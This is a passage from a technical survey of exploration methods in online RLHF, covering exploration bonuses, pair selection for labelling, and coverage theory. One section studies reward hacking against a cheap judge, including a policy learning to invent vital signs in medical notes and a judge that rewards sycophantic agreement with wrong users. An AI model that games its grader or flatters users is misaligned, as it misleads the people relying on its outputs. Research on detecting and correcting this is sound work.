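The formulas also cannot apply literally to long responses. If a 500-token answer has an average token probability of 0.8, its total probability is about 10^−48. A bonus of −π(y) would have no effect and a bonus of 1/π(y) would dominate the loss, so the experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities. The experiments also computed the bonus only on rejected responses, much like the shortcut that the paper criticises in VPO.

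### Comparing against the right response

A bonus can make the learner try an uncertain response, but the comparison helps only if the other response in the pair is well chosen. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how VPO can fail when it is not, using an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy makes the three equally likely, and the calibration policy puts more than half of its weight on the best one.

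With probability 4/9, the first pair omits the best response, so the learner has no evidence about how the other two compare with it. The bonus then favours a reward function in which at least one of those two is far better. The policy gives the best response a probability below exp(−ηR) and keeps comparing the other two with each other, which never corrects the mistake. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 short of the optimum until round ½ exp(ηR), which is about 11,000 rounds when R = 1 and η = 10. The bonus causes this failure, since the reference covers all three responses equally well.

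XPO takes its second response from the reference, which creates a different problem when rewards span a wide range. Suppose a prompt has one poor response with reward 0 and two good ones with rewards 8 and 10, and the reference almost always gives the poor one. Against the poor response, the good ones win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so the learner would need around ten thousand comparisons to learn which is better. If people compared the two good responses directly, they would choose the better one 88% of the time, and a handful of labels would be enough.

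Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the factor exp(R) in earlier bounds to the slope of the logistic function, which is close to zero when the reward gap is large. The error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated preference probability divided by this slope, so at large gaps a tiny error in the probability can correspond to a large error in the reward.

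Li and Yan use almost the same example to prove a lower bound for sampling in the style of XPO and SELM. Suppose the reference gives each good response a probability of 1/κ. With probability at least 1/64, the learner stays short of the optimum for min(κ, ½ exp(R)) rounds, which is about 11,000 when R is 10 and κ is at least that large. The theorem guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, but at η = 10 the stuck learner in this example splits its draws evenly between the two good responses and falls about 0.93 short. The exponential in the XPO bound therefore reflects a real weakness of comparing against a poor fixed policy. Xie and colleagues had attributed it to the Bradley–Terry model, which is not necessarily the cause.

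### Removing the exponential

Chen and colleagues change both the bonus and the sampling. Their algorithm POPO replaces the reward in the bonus with a win rate, the probability, according to the fitted reward, that the learner's response beats one from a sampling policy. A second algorithm, SE-POPO, runs POPO in stages and uses the policy from each stage as the fixed sampling policy for the next.

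The proof uses a lemma that converts win rates into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's response and y′ the sampling policy's response. If y is better than y′ by at most 1 in reward, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R × [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

The conversion introduces a factor of 20R instead of exp(R), provided that the learner is not much better than the sampling policy. Updating the sampling policy in stages keeps that gap small. According to Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO is the first online RLHF algorithm for which the number of samples grows only polynomially with the reward range.

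The algorithm of Li and Yan updates the comparison in every round. It uses the current policy as the calibration policy and asks people to compare a response from that policy with one from the previous policy. For a fixed number of separate responses and no prompts, its regret grows as

κ^(1/η) × T^((1 + η)/(1 + 2η))

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, the reward range and ln T. In this bound κ measures more generally how badly the reference underweights responses that people strongly prefer. The exponent of T is 2/3 at η = 1 and about 0.52 at η = 10. A stronger penalty therefore makes this bound worse, whereas it speeds up learning in the results on greedy sampling and KL-UCB. Li and Yan conjecture that any method must accept a slower rate in T to avoid the exponentials. Because the bound is polynomial in the number of separate responses, it says little about text.

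Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address a different gap. The bonuses of XPO and POPO do not measure how well past comparisons cover a given response. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by the average of a frozen model's internal activations, compressed to 512 numbers. Let ψ be the difference between the representations of two responses. The method keeps a matrix A, which is a small multiple of the identity plus the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons, and calculates

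b = γ √(ψᵀ A⁻¹ ψ)

The bonus b is large when past comparisons provide little information about the kind of difference between the two responses. The theoretical version of DEPO adds b to the estimated reward gap before converting the gap to a win rate. When the comparisons vary enough, its regret bound improves on the worst case by roughly a factor of the square root of the number of features. The bound still grows exponentially with the reward scale, which is the problem SE-POPO addresses.

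The loss in the experiments follows the theory only loosely. To avoid extra sampling, it evaluates the bonus on responses already in the data. On those responses, b does not depend on the policy being trained, so it cannot directly shift probability towards uncertain responses. It only rescales how strongly each existing response affects the update. As printed, the loss also raises the probability of the sampling policy's responses, while XPO lowers it.

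### Results with language models

The XPO paper is theoretical, so the best evidence on XPO comes from later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each method. A reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. These are the scores after the third round:

| Benchmark | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 41.56 ± 0.60 |
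| Win rate, held-out prompts (%) | 72.5 ± 0.66 | 72.9 ± 0.57 | 73.2 ± 0.54 | 74.1 ± 0.53 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.29 ± 0.34 | 8.21 ± 0.41 | 8.38 ± 0.38 | 8.45 ± 0.36 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 77.38 ± 0.62 | 78.41 ± 0.46 | 77.63 ± 0.49 | 78.39 ± 0.42 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 63.08 ± 0.38 | 63.12 ± 0.62 | 63.18 ± 0.41 | 63.23 ± 0.40 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, the differences are clearly larger than the variation only on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat. DEPO gains 5.4 points over DPO there, and XPO gains 2.1. On held-out prompts, DEPO's gain of 1.6 points is about twice the combined variation, while XPO's gain of 0.4 is well within it. The gaps on MT-Bench and MMLU are too small to show a real difference.

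Tuning may explain part of DEPO's lead. Its win rate on held-out prompts was 72.2% with a tenth of the chosen bonus weight and 72.4% with double the weight, both slightly below plain DPO's. A developer who could not search for the right weight might gain nothing from the bonus.

All the methods in this comparison used POPO's sampling design, so the XPO column does not test the algorithm in the XPO theorem. In a separate test of sampling, DEPO's average reward on AlpacaEval prompts was 0.21 when it drew both responses from the current policy and −2.63 when it drew one from the previous policy and one from the reference policy. The win rate fell only from 92.5% to 91.7%. The drop in reward is consistent with the argument that a model learns little from comparisons against a weak reference.

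Li and colleagues also compared the methods over three rounds, again with a reward model as the judge. This table shows win rates against the starting model under a KL penalty:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.71–81.00% | 74.34–74.98% |

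XPO, SELM and VPO each beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other, by no more than 1.5 points. GEB gained between 1.2 and 2.6 points. The paper doesn't report run-to-run variation. If that variation is similar to the 0.5 to 0.7 points in Zhang and colleagues' table, the GEB gains are suggestive and the other differences are mostly noise. GEB barely changed the variety of wording. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% with DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% with GEB.

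The original papers on the other methods are more favourable. *Self-Exploring Language Models* reports consistent improvements on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench with two models, and Chen and colleagues report that SE-POPO beats its baselines by a large margin. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, POPO beat XPO by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.3 on held-out prompts.

Ordinary chat is a weak test of exploration because the starting model already gives good answers to most prompts. Two experiments used harder tasks with automatic checks. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems and preferred whichever program passed more test cases. On medium problems, DPO raised the share solved at the first attempt from 3.8% to 14.5%, XPO raised it to 15.2%, and DEPO raised it to 18.8%. On hard problems, the three methods scored between 8.7% and 9.7%.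 Most of the improvement on medium problems came from the preference training itself, not the exploration bonuses, and the scores come without error estimates.

Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems, removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. They then measured pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct. On OlympiadBench, it was 57.8% with DPO and between 64.6% and 65.8% with GEB. On AIME 2025, it was 23.2% with DPO and between 28.2% and 29.5% with GEB, a difference of less than two problems out of 30.

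These are the largest gains from a bonus in any of the papers, and they occur where theory predicts, on problems that the starting model seldom answers correctly. But DPO is the only baseline, so the experiment cannot show whether XPO would have done as well, and the paper does not report variation between runs. The filter is also mild, since it usually keeps a problem that the model solves once in ten attempts, and ordinary sampling would soon find a correct answer to such a problem.

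## Choosing which responses people compare

A learner can also explore without adding a bonus to the training loss, by sampling several responses to a prompt from its current policy and choosing which two a person should compare. The unchosen responses use compute but need no labels, so this method can reduce the number of labels the learner needs. It cannot find responses that the policy almost never produces, because it only chooses among the policy's samples.

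### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

When a reward model predicts that people will prefer response A to response B half the time, the prediction alone does not show whether another label would be useful. The two responses may be about equally good, in which case a label would teach the model little. But if the model has not learned which response is better, a label would help a lot.

An epistemic neural network can distinguish a likely tie between two responses from a lack of data about which is better. It has many small reward predictors, called heads, on top of one shared language model. If every head predicts a 50% chance that people prefer the first response, the pair is probably a tie. If half the heads predict 10% and the rest 90%, the average is still 50%, but the data don't yet show which response is better.

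Heads that learn from the same comparisons could end up agreeing even about unfamiliar responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) prevent this by building each of 100 heads from two small networks whose outputs are added together. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the comparisons. The second network learns to compensate for the first on familiar kinds of response, so the heads agree there, but it has not learned to do so on unfamiliar kinds, so the heads differ.

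Their algorithm uses this disagreement to choose pairs, which they call information-directed exploration:

1. For each prompt, the learner samples sixteen responses from its current policy, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other.
3. The learner sends the rater the pair for which the 100 predictions have the largest variance.
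4. After a batch of 64 comparisons, it updates the reward model and the policy.

One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Four ways to collect 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the method on Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts and kept another 1,000 for the final evaluation. A simulated rater supplied all the labels. They compared four algorithms:

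| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Updates to the policy | Pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the last retraining | Retrained from scratch every 400 batches | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every batch | Random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every batch | Most disputed two of sixteen |

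The information-directed learner used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance the offline learner reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction is the paper's main measured result, but it comes from several changes combined, and only the choice of disputed pairs is deliberate exploration.

Another difference is that the online learner always samples responses from its latest policy, which is passive exploration. According to the paper, it samples 2,048 responses for every batch of 64 labels, compared with 256 for the offline learner. It uses the extra responses to train the policy on the best and worst of every 16, as scored by the reward model. Part of the gain of online over offline learning therefore comes from extra compute.

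Another change, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge, adds a small positive constant ε to a multiplier in the policy update. Without the nudge, the update multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that the response beats the other one in its pair. If p is 0.7 for one response and ε is 0.05, the nudge raises that response's multiplier from 0.20 to 0.25 and the other's from −0.20 to −0.15. Without the nudge, performance rose and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse final results.

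The nudge favours whatever the policy already samples, as a lower baseline in a policy gradient would. It does not depend on uncertainty, so it is not exploration. Both online algorithms use it, so it cannot explain any difference between them.

The fairest test of deliberate exploration is therefore to compare the online and information-directed learners. They share the nudge, the sixteen candidates and nearly the same updates. The information-directed learner has a larger reward head, but the paper reports that larger heads did not help the other algorithms. The chosen pair also feeds into the policy update, so a better pair can help in two ways. The information-directed learner did better, and the paper calls both the gain from online learning and the gain from uncertainty-guided choice "enormous". But it plots the win rates as curves and gives no figure for either gain alone, so if the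 online learner was no worse than the offline one, the tenfold saving is an upper limit on what choosing pairs contributed at that point.

The convergence theorems for greedy sampling do not cover these learners, whose penalty ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent weights instead of the fixed reference model. The policy can therefore drift far from where it started.

### The thousandfold projection

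Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match offline training on a billion. They fitted each learner's win rate against the starting model with the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. Setting two such curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n information-directed ones grows as n raised to the ratio of the two b values. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500.

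With 200,000 training prompts, the projection extends the information-directed curve at least fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold. The formula also assumes that every win rate eventually approaches 100%, which would require an unlimited reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model. Both curves must therefore flatten at some point, and the size of the gain depends heavily on where they do so.

### The simulated rater

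The rater was a reward model trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the learner. It chose between responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The rater was deliberately larger because people's preferences may also be more complicated than anything the learner can represent.

But the learner also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which the simulator follows exactly. Real raters may deviate from it, for example by tiring or by misjudging the pairs on which the heads disagree. The simulator also determines the final win rates, so a policy that exploited its quirks would appear to have improved.

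Other researchers cannot easily check the results, because the prompts come from an internal collection and the paper states that it does not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

### Thompson sampling over responses

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, found that seeking the most informative pair was not the best strategy. The experiments kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, the learner sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano, a small model, and chose two for a simulated rater to compare. At test time, it used best-of-n sampling, drawing 100 responses and returning the one its reward model scored highest.

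They compared passive sampling with three ways to choose the pair. The first favours responses with high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty. The second, infomax, picks the pair on which the predictions of ten reward heads differ most, as the 2026 algorithm does with a hundred heads. The third, double Thompson sampling, picks a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then keeps drawing heads at random until one gives a different top response.

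Infomax led to fast early progress but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, because it can choose comparisons that would not change which response the learner gives. Suppose six of ten heads rank response A first and four rank B first. All ten score C below A, but by different amounts. Infomax may select C for comparison, while double Thompson sampling compares A with B. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000.

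The method that ignores uncertainty can also fail to correct a mistake. For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time, but after 40,000 comparisons this method still favoured the other. Double Thompson sampling also made this mistake at times, but its heads continued to give different predictions, and it recovered.

The 2026 team does not explain why it returned to infomax. One possible reason is that its candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer of them are responses the learner already knows to be poor. Results in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) fit this explanation. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the policy as well as the reward model, and distinguished two situations.

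Double Thompson sampling suits a live service, where the raters are users and both responses should be good. With paid annotators, a poor response does no harm as long as the comparison is informative. For this case, Liu and colleagues choose the first response by Thompson sampling and the second to maximise the heads' disagreement about which of the two would win. In their tests, this method improved the final policy fastest, followed by pure disagreement and then double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling did best on the quality of the responses shown during training.

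The full SEA system needed between a half and a fifth as many comparisons as passive online DPO on a summarisation task, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Part of this reduction comes from also training the policy on preferences that SEA's own reward heads predict. In an ablation with the smallest model, actively choosing which responses to compare helped even without that step. In the same experiments, XPO slightly beat passive sampling at 1 billion parameters but did worse at the two larger sizes.

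### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that an active selection rule for online DPO had little advantage over random selection at equal budgets. The rule first selects prompts or responses on which the policy is uncertain, then filters pairs by reward margin. A modern model's own samples may already be varied enough that active selection adds little, which would support passive exploration.

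*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that double Thompson sampling and a related bandit method did worse than random selection for building preference datasets. Both methods found strong responses, as intended, but paired them with other strong responses, which gave a weak training signal. Rules that paired a strong response with a clearly weaker one worked better. Liu and colleagues had also suggested that pairs of similar quality produce smaller training gradients.

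*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues almost the opposite, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Let d be the difference in reward between two responses and ψ the difference in their features. One comparison then provides information about the weights in proportion to

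σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)) × ψψᵀ

The part that depends on d is the slope of the logistic function, which is largest at a tie, so the formula favours asking people to compare responses of nearly equal quality. But two strong responses are often good in the same way, which makes ψ small and the comparison uninformative. By this formula, the most useful pairs are close in quality and different in content. It concerns only how well the learner estimates the reward, and a DPO dataset must also include examples of responses the policy should avoid.

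### Checking a cheap judge before training against it

Developers often train against a cheap substitute for human judgement, such as a language model that acts as a judge and grades responses. If the judge overrates a rare kind of response, training will make that kind common. The policy then scores well with the judge but badly with people, which is known as reward hacking. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which responses experts should check so that a developer can correct the judge before training.

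Let h be the true reward, j the judge's score and r the corrected score. The experts check responses drawn from some distribution ρ. If training finds the exact Gibbs policy π_r, its regularised shortfall satisfies

J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (η/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r)

The variance measures how wrong the corrected judge still is on responses like those the experts checked. C is the largest coverage coefficient, with ρ in place of the reference, over the Gibbs policies on the path from r to h. The proof for greedy sampling uses the same kind of path. C can be enormous when the samples come from the base model, because they rarely include the responses that training will favour.

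Nobody knows h in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that h and r both lie within a known distance of j. Let m(y) be the highest probability that the Gibbs policy of any such reward gives to response y, and let Z be the sum of m(y) over all responses. For any ρ, the largest ratio m(y)/ρ(y) is at least the average ratio under ρ, which is Z. Choosing ρ(y) = m(y)/Z makes every ratio equal to Z, so it minimises the largest ratio. They call this distribution the envelope.

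The envelope has a simple formula. If the policy trained against the uncorrected judge gives a response probability s, then

m = s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−ησ))

where σ is the most by which the judge may have underrated that response relative to the others. Suppose there are two responses, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 under the judge-trained policy, η is 4 and σ is 1. The rarer response then gets about 43% of the checks. In practice, the developer draws samples from the judge-trained policy and discards some of the more probable ones.

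Another theorem covers a simplified case in which the judge overrates K bad responses, each of which needs its own check. The base model produces these responses with total probability ε. Any method needs on the order of K log K checks. The envelope achieves this if optimisation is strong enough, while sampling from the base model takes about 1/ε times as many checks.

The main experiment used notes of doctors' appointments. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the notes, and a larger one graded them for completeness. The grader gave credit for vital signs such as blood pressure even when Qwen3-4B had invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger language model, stood in for expert physicians and checked eight notes. Another model then rewrote the grading instructions based on the errors GPT-5.6 Terra had found.

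When the eight checked notes came from the base model, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs after 128 updates of DPO against the corrected grader. The share was 1.0% when the checked notes came from the envelope, and it had been 1.6% before training. The 95% interval for the difference between the two sources of checked notes is wide, from about 5 to 41 percentage points, because there were only three training seeds and sixteen test appointments.

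An appendix tests a simpler alternative, which is to check ordinary samples from the judge-trained policy. These are the results after 64 updates, over 192 notes for each method:

| Source of checked notes | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.589 | 29 | 6.72 |
| Judge-trained policy | 0.680 | 1 | 3.56 |
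| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 | 4.62 |

The simpler method did at least as well as the envelope. Sampling from the judge-trained policy is passive exploration, and only the reweighting towards rarer responses is deliberate, so this experiment gives no evidence that deliberate exploration helped. The two methods had selected 17 of the same 24 notes. The developers had tuned the limit on σ, within a permitted range of 2 to 256, so that the sampler would keep about 80% of its draws. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, the judge's relative error cannot exceed 2. The limit therefore served more to control how many draws the sampler kept than to estimate how wrong the judge might be.

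Reweighting helped somewhat in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A language model chose between two answers to a trivia question after the user had suggested the wrong one, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated the Gibbs policies exactly instead of training, and at η = 4 the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 checks, the error rate was 33.5% with base-model samples, 4.8% with samples from the judge-trained policy and 2.1% with the envelope.

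The difference was much larger in a simulation where the judge gave four bad responses scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At η = 2, the judge-trained policy produced the most overrated response about 400 times as often as the next. After 64 checks, sampling from this policy had corrected only that error and left regret above 3.4, compared with less than 0.2 for the envelope. Retraining after each correction should eventually expose the other errors, but each would take another training run.

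The envelope is hardest to sample in this kind of problem. In the smallest version of the simulation, with five possible responses, drawing and discarding would take about 13 million draws for each response kept. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose instead to fine-tune a model with a bonus for responses that the judge-trained policy rarely gives. This worked in problems small enough to list every response, but they say no one has yet demonstrated a scalable version for language models.

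## What the pretrained model must already cover

A learner that chooses its comparisons well can manage with few labels, but it can only choose among responses it has drawn. If the model almost never produces a good response, the learner needs more computation to find one. How much more depends largely on how well the model covers good responses. Coverage therefore matters for two of the senses in which exploration may be needed: to converge with little compute, and to reach behaviour that the starting model hardly ever shows.

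### Labels and samples as separate costs

Foster and colleagues study a learner that can discover responses only by sampling, and they count labels and samples separately. The learner submits a prompt and receives one response y and its features φ(y), a list of d numbers that describe the response. It does not know in advance which responses the model tends to produce or what their features are.

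The policies all have the form

π_θ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(η θ·φ(y)) / Z

where θ is a list of d weights and θ·φ(y) is the weighted sum of the features. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the Gibbs policy is one of these policies. This linear softmax form roughly describes a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Fine-tuning usually changes much more than that, although Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that it behaves as if the features stayed nearly fixed.

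Online DPO requests a reward label for every response it samples, so it needs equal numbers of labels and samples, and poor coverage can make both very large. With direct rewards and linear softmax policies, XPO's exploration bonus lets it get within ε of the optimum using on the order of d²/ε² labels, however poorly the reference model covers good responses. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the number of samples independent of coverage in this way.

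### One hidden response

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an algorithm gets within 1/4 of the optimum, with probability at least 3/4, on every problem with at most Y possible responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C. The theorem states that it must either request at least Y/8 rewards or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min( exp(d/(2η²)), exp(η/2), C )

For text, Y is so large that requesting Y/8 rewards is out of the question.

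The proof uses a problem with a single prompt. The reference almost always gives a dull response with reward 0. With a small probability p it gives a hidden response with reward 1. All remaining responses have reward 0, and the reference never gives them. The hidden response's feature vector is a random unit vector in d dimensions, and every other response's feature vector is zero. With η = 20 and p = exp(−10), or about one in 22,000, the optimal policy gives the hidden response more than 99.99% of the time. It scores 0.5 after the penalty, while the reference scores almost 0.

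The learner can look for the hidden response in three ways. It can guess responses and request their rewards, which takes a number of labels proportional to Y. It can draw from the reference, which takes about 22,000 draws on average. Or it can pick some weights θ and draw from π_θ, hoping that the new policy favours the hidden response. The third way is hardly better than drawing from the reference, because a guessed direction in a high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to the right one. With d = 8,000, the chance that the overlap between the two directions exceeds 1/η is at most exp(−10), and a smaller overlap raises the odds of the hidden response less than threefold.

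The example also shows that a learner can need far fewer labels than responses. A learner that draws 22,000 responses and identifies the only unusual one needs just one label to confirm that it is good.

Foster and colleagues summarise the lower bound on samples as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(ηR), but the theorem, which has R = 1, contains exp(η/2) and gives a large bound only when there are many features. For a given number of features d, the first two terms allow the largest bound when η is the cube root of d, where both equal exp(½ d^(1/3)). Leaving aside an unknown constant, this is about 3,000 samples with 4,096 features, and a bound of a million samples would require about 21,000 features. The theorem shows that no algorithm can in general avoid needing more samples when coverage is poor, but it does not imply that any particular project will need an enormous number.

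The limit also depends on the learner discovering responses only by sampling from its own model. Unlike this learner, a developer can look up the probability the model assigns to any text. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such access might reveal more and make lower bounds harder to prove. A developer can also get the hidden response from an outside source, such as an expert or a stronger model.

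### An algorithm with few labels

SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, keeps labels low and makes the number of samples depend on coverage only polynomially. It needs to sample only from the reference policy, and it works in two phases:

1. For each new prompt, the learner draws pairs of responses from the reference. For each pair, it calculates DEPO's uncertainty measure, √(ψᵀ Σ⁻¹ ψ), from the difference ψ between their features and a matrix Σ that summarises the pairs labelled so far.
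2. When this number exceeds a threshold ν, the learner requests rewards for both responses, updates Σ and moves on to the next prompt. It discards all other pairs without labelling them.
3. In the second phase, the learner begins each round by fitting θ to all the observed reward differences by least squares.
4. It then draws one response from the reference and another from the Gibbs policy of a cautious reward estimate. This estimate treats the second response as no better or worse than the first if the pair's uncertainty is above ν. The learner requests both rewards and starts the next round.

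The algorithm returns the policy of a randomly chosen round from the second phase.

Here the uncertainty measure decides which pairs get labels. Each labelled pair multiplies the determinant of Σ by at least 1 + ν², but the determinant can grow only about as fast as the d-th power of the number of labelled pairs. The learner therefore runs out of pairs uncertain enough to label after a number of labels polynomial in d and 1/ν, however many responses it draws. Drawing more responses helps it find rare kinds of response and requires only more compute.

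The caution in the second phase limits how many draws the learner needs. The learner samples from a Gibbs policy by drawing responses from the reference policy and rejecting some of them. The number of draws this takes is about the largest ratio of a response's probability under the Gibbs policy to its probability under the reference. Overestimating one rare response could push that ratio far above the coverage coefficient C, and ignoring uncertain estimates prevents this for most prompts. The second phase is therefore pessimistic, and all of the deliberate exploration happens in the first phase, when the learner chooses what to label.

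For ε below 1/η, and leaving out logarithms, the guarantee is

labels ≈ η R² d² / ε

samples ≈ C × η² R² × labels²

If C rises from a thousand to a million, the learner needs a thousand times as many samples but the same number of labels. The algorithm matches the lower bound only up to very large polynomial factors. With d = 100, η = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give a million labels and 10^14 × C samples. If the learner receives preferences instead of direct rewards, the number of labels is also multiplied by a factor exponential in R.

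SpannerSampling's final policy also needs about C draws from the reference model for each response, much as in best-of-n sampling. To avoid this extra sampling for every user, a developer would have to train another model on these responses so that it writes good ones directly.

### Why a better training loss is not enough

Developers would find it more convenient to change only the training loss, as XPO, VPO and SELM do, and then label the new policy's responses. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if every response it labels is an ordinary sample from some policy in the class. Any method that finds its policy by minimising a loss and labels that policy's samples is therefore proper.

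They prove that no proper algorithm can keep both its number of labels polynomial in d, η, 1/ε and 1/δ and its running time polynomial in d, exp(η), 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. SpannerSampling does both when R = 1. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

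The proof turns such a puzzle into a fine-tuning problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which is true if a few variables have particular values. The task is to choose values that make as many clauses true as possible. Each clause becomes a response, and each choice of values becomes a setting of θ. The policy π_θ puts almost all its probability on a useless response unless θ satisfies many clauses. A proper learner can therefore collect informative labels only by first solving the puzzle.

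SpannerSampling avoids this because it draws many responses and labels only the informative ones. The methods that pick the most disputed pair out of sixteen samples are improper in the same sense, so the theorem does not apply to them.

If the conjecture is true, XPO has no efficient implementation for linear softmax policies in the worst case, which settles a question that Xie and colleagues had raised. This is little evidence of how XPO behaves on ordinary prompts, because the proof relies on a problem built to make good settings of θ hard to find. Gradient descent often finds good solutions to problems that are intractable in the worst case.

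### Covering steps instead of whole solutions

Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, given that the earlier ones are right. The probability of the whole solution is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so a learner that draws complete solutions needs about a million attempts to find it. If a checker could confirm each step before the learner continued, the learner would need two draws per step on average, or 40 draws in all.

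Coverage can be measured over whole responses or over single tokens. The token-level coefficient is the largest ratio, over every position and every partial text, between the next-token probabilities of the optimal policy and the reference. If each of 20 steps offers two equally likely options, this coefficient is at most 2, while the coefficient for whole responses can approach 2^20.

Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, MultiTurnSpannerSampling, which needs a number of samples polynomial in the token-level coefficient. It uses rewards only for complete responses, so it doesn't need a checker for each step. It learns a policy for the last position first and works backwards, so when it evaluates an earlier choice, it already has a policy for continuing the partial text. It also collects a set of informative partial texts and returns to them to try different continuations. This is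 easy with a language model, which can continue from any text the learner supplies.

The algorithm needs the stronger assumption that, at every position, the optimal policy is a linear softmax policy over next tokens, with features that depend on the text so far. A reward that is linear in the features of the whole response does not guarantee this. Foster and colleagues call the assumption fairly minimal for policies that generate text token by token.

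The gain from step-by-step exploration depends on this assumption, because the features must show which partial solutions are promising. For example, a problem with 20 two-way choices has about a million possible solutions. If only one is correct, each is equally likely to be the correct one, and no feature distinguishes a correct half-solution from a wrong one, then trying steps separately does not help, and any learner needs about half a million labels on average. Giving every partial solution its own feature would restore the assumption, but d would then be in the millions, and the guarantee, which is polynomial in d, would be too weak to be useful.

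Foster and colleagues regard this result as a proof of concept, because its other polynomial factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's. The bounds do not depend on the number of possible actions, so a step can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

### How pretraining produces coverage

Small improvements at each step have a large effect on whole solutions. If pretraining raised the probability of each step from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of the 20-step solution would rise from one in a million to about one in 27,000. The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the training text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss can be a misleading measure of how well a model covers good responses, although the effect of small per-step improvements might suggest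 otherwise.

They replace the single coverage coefficient with a coverage profile. Let π_D be the distribution of the training data and π̂ the trained model. For each number N,

Cov_N = probability that π_D(y) / π̂(y) ≥ N, with y drawn from π_D

Cov_N is the share of the data, drawn from the distribution π_D, that the model underweights by a factor of N or more. If π_D is replaced with a policy that does some task well, Cov_N gives, up to constants, how far best-of-N sampling falls short of that policy. If the data distribution gives correct answers 10% of the time, good coverage of the data carries over to the task with about ten times the error and ten times the samples.

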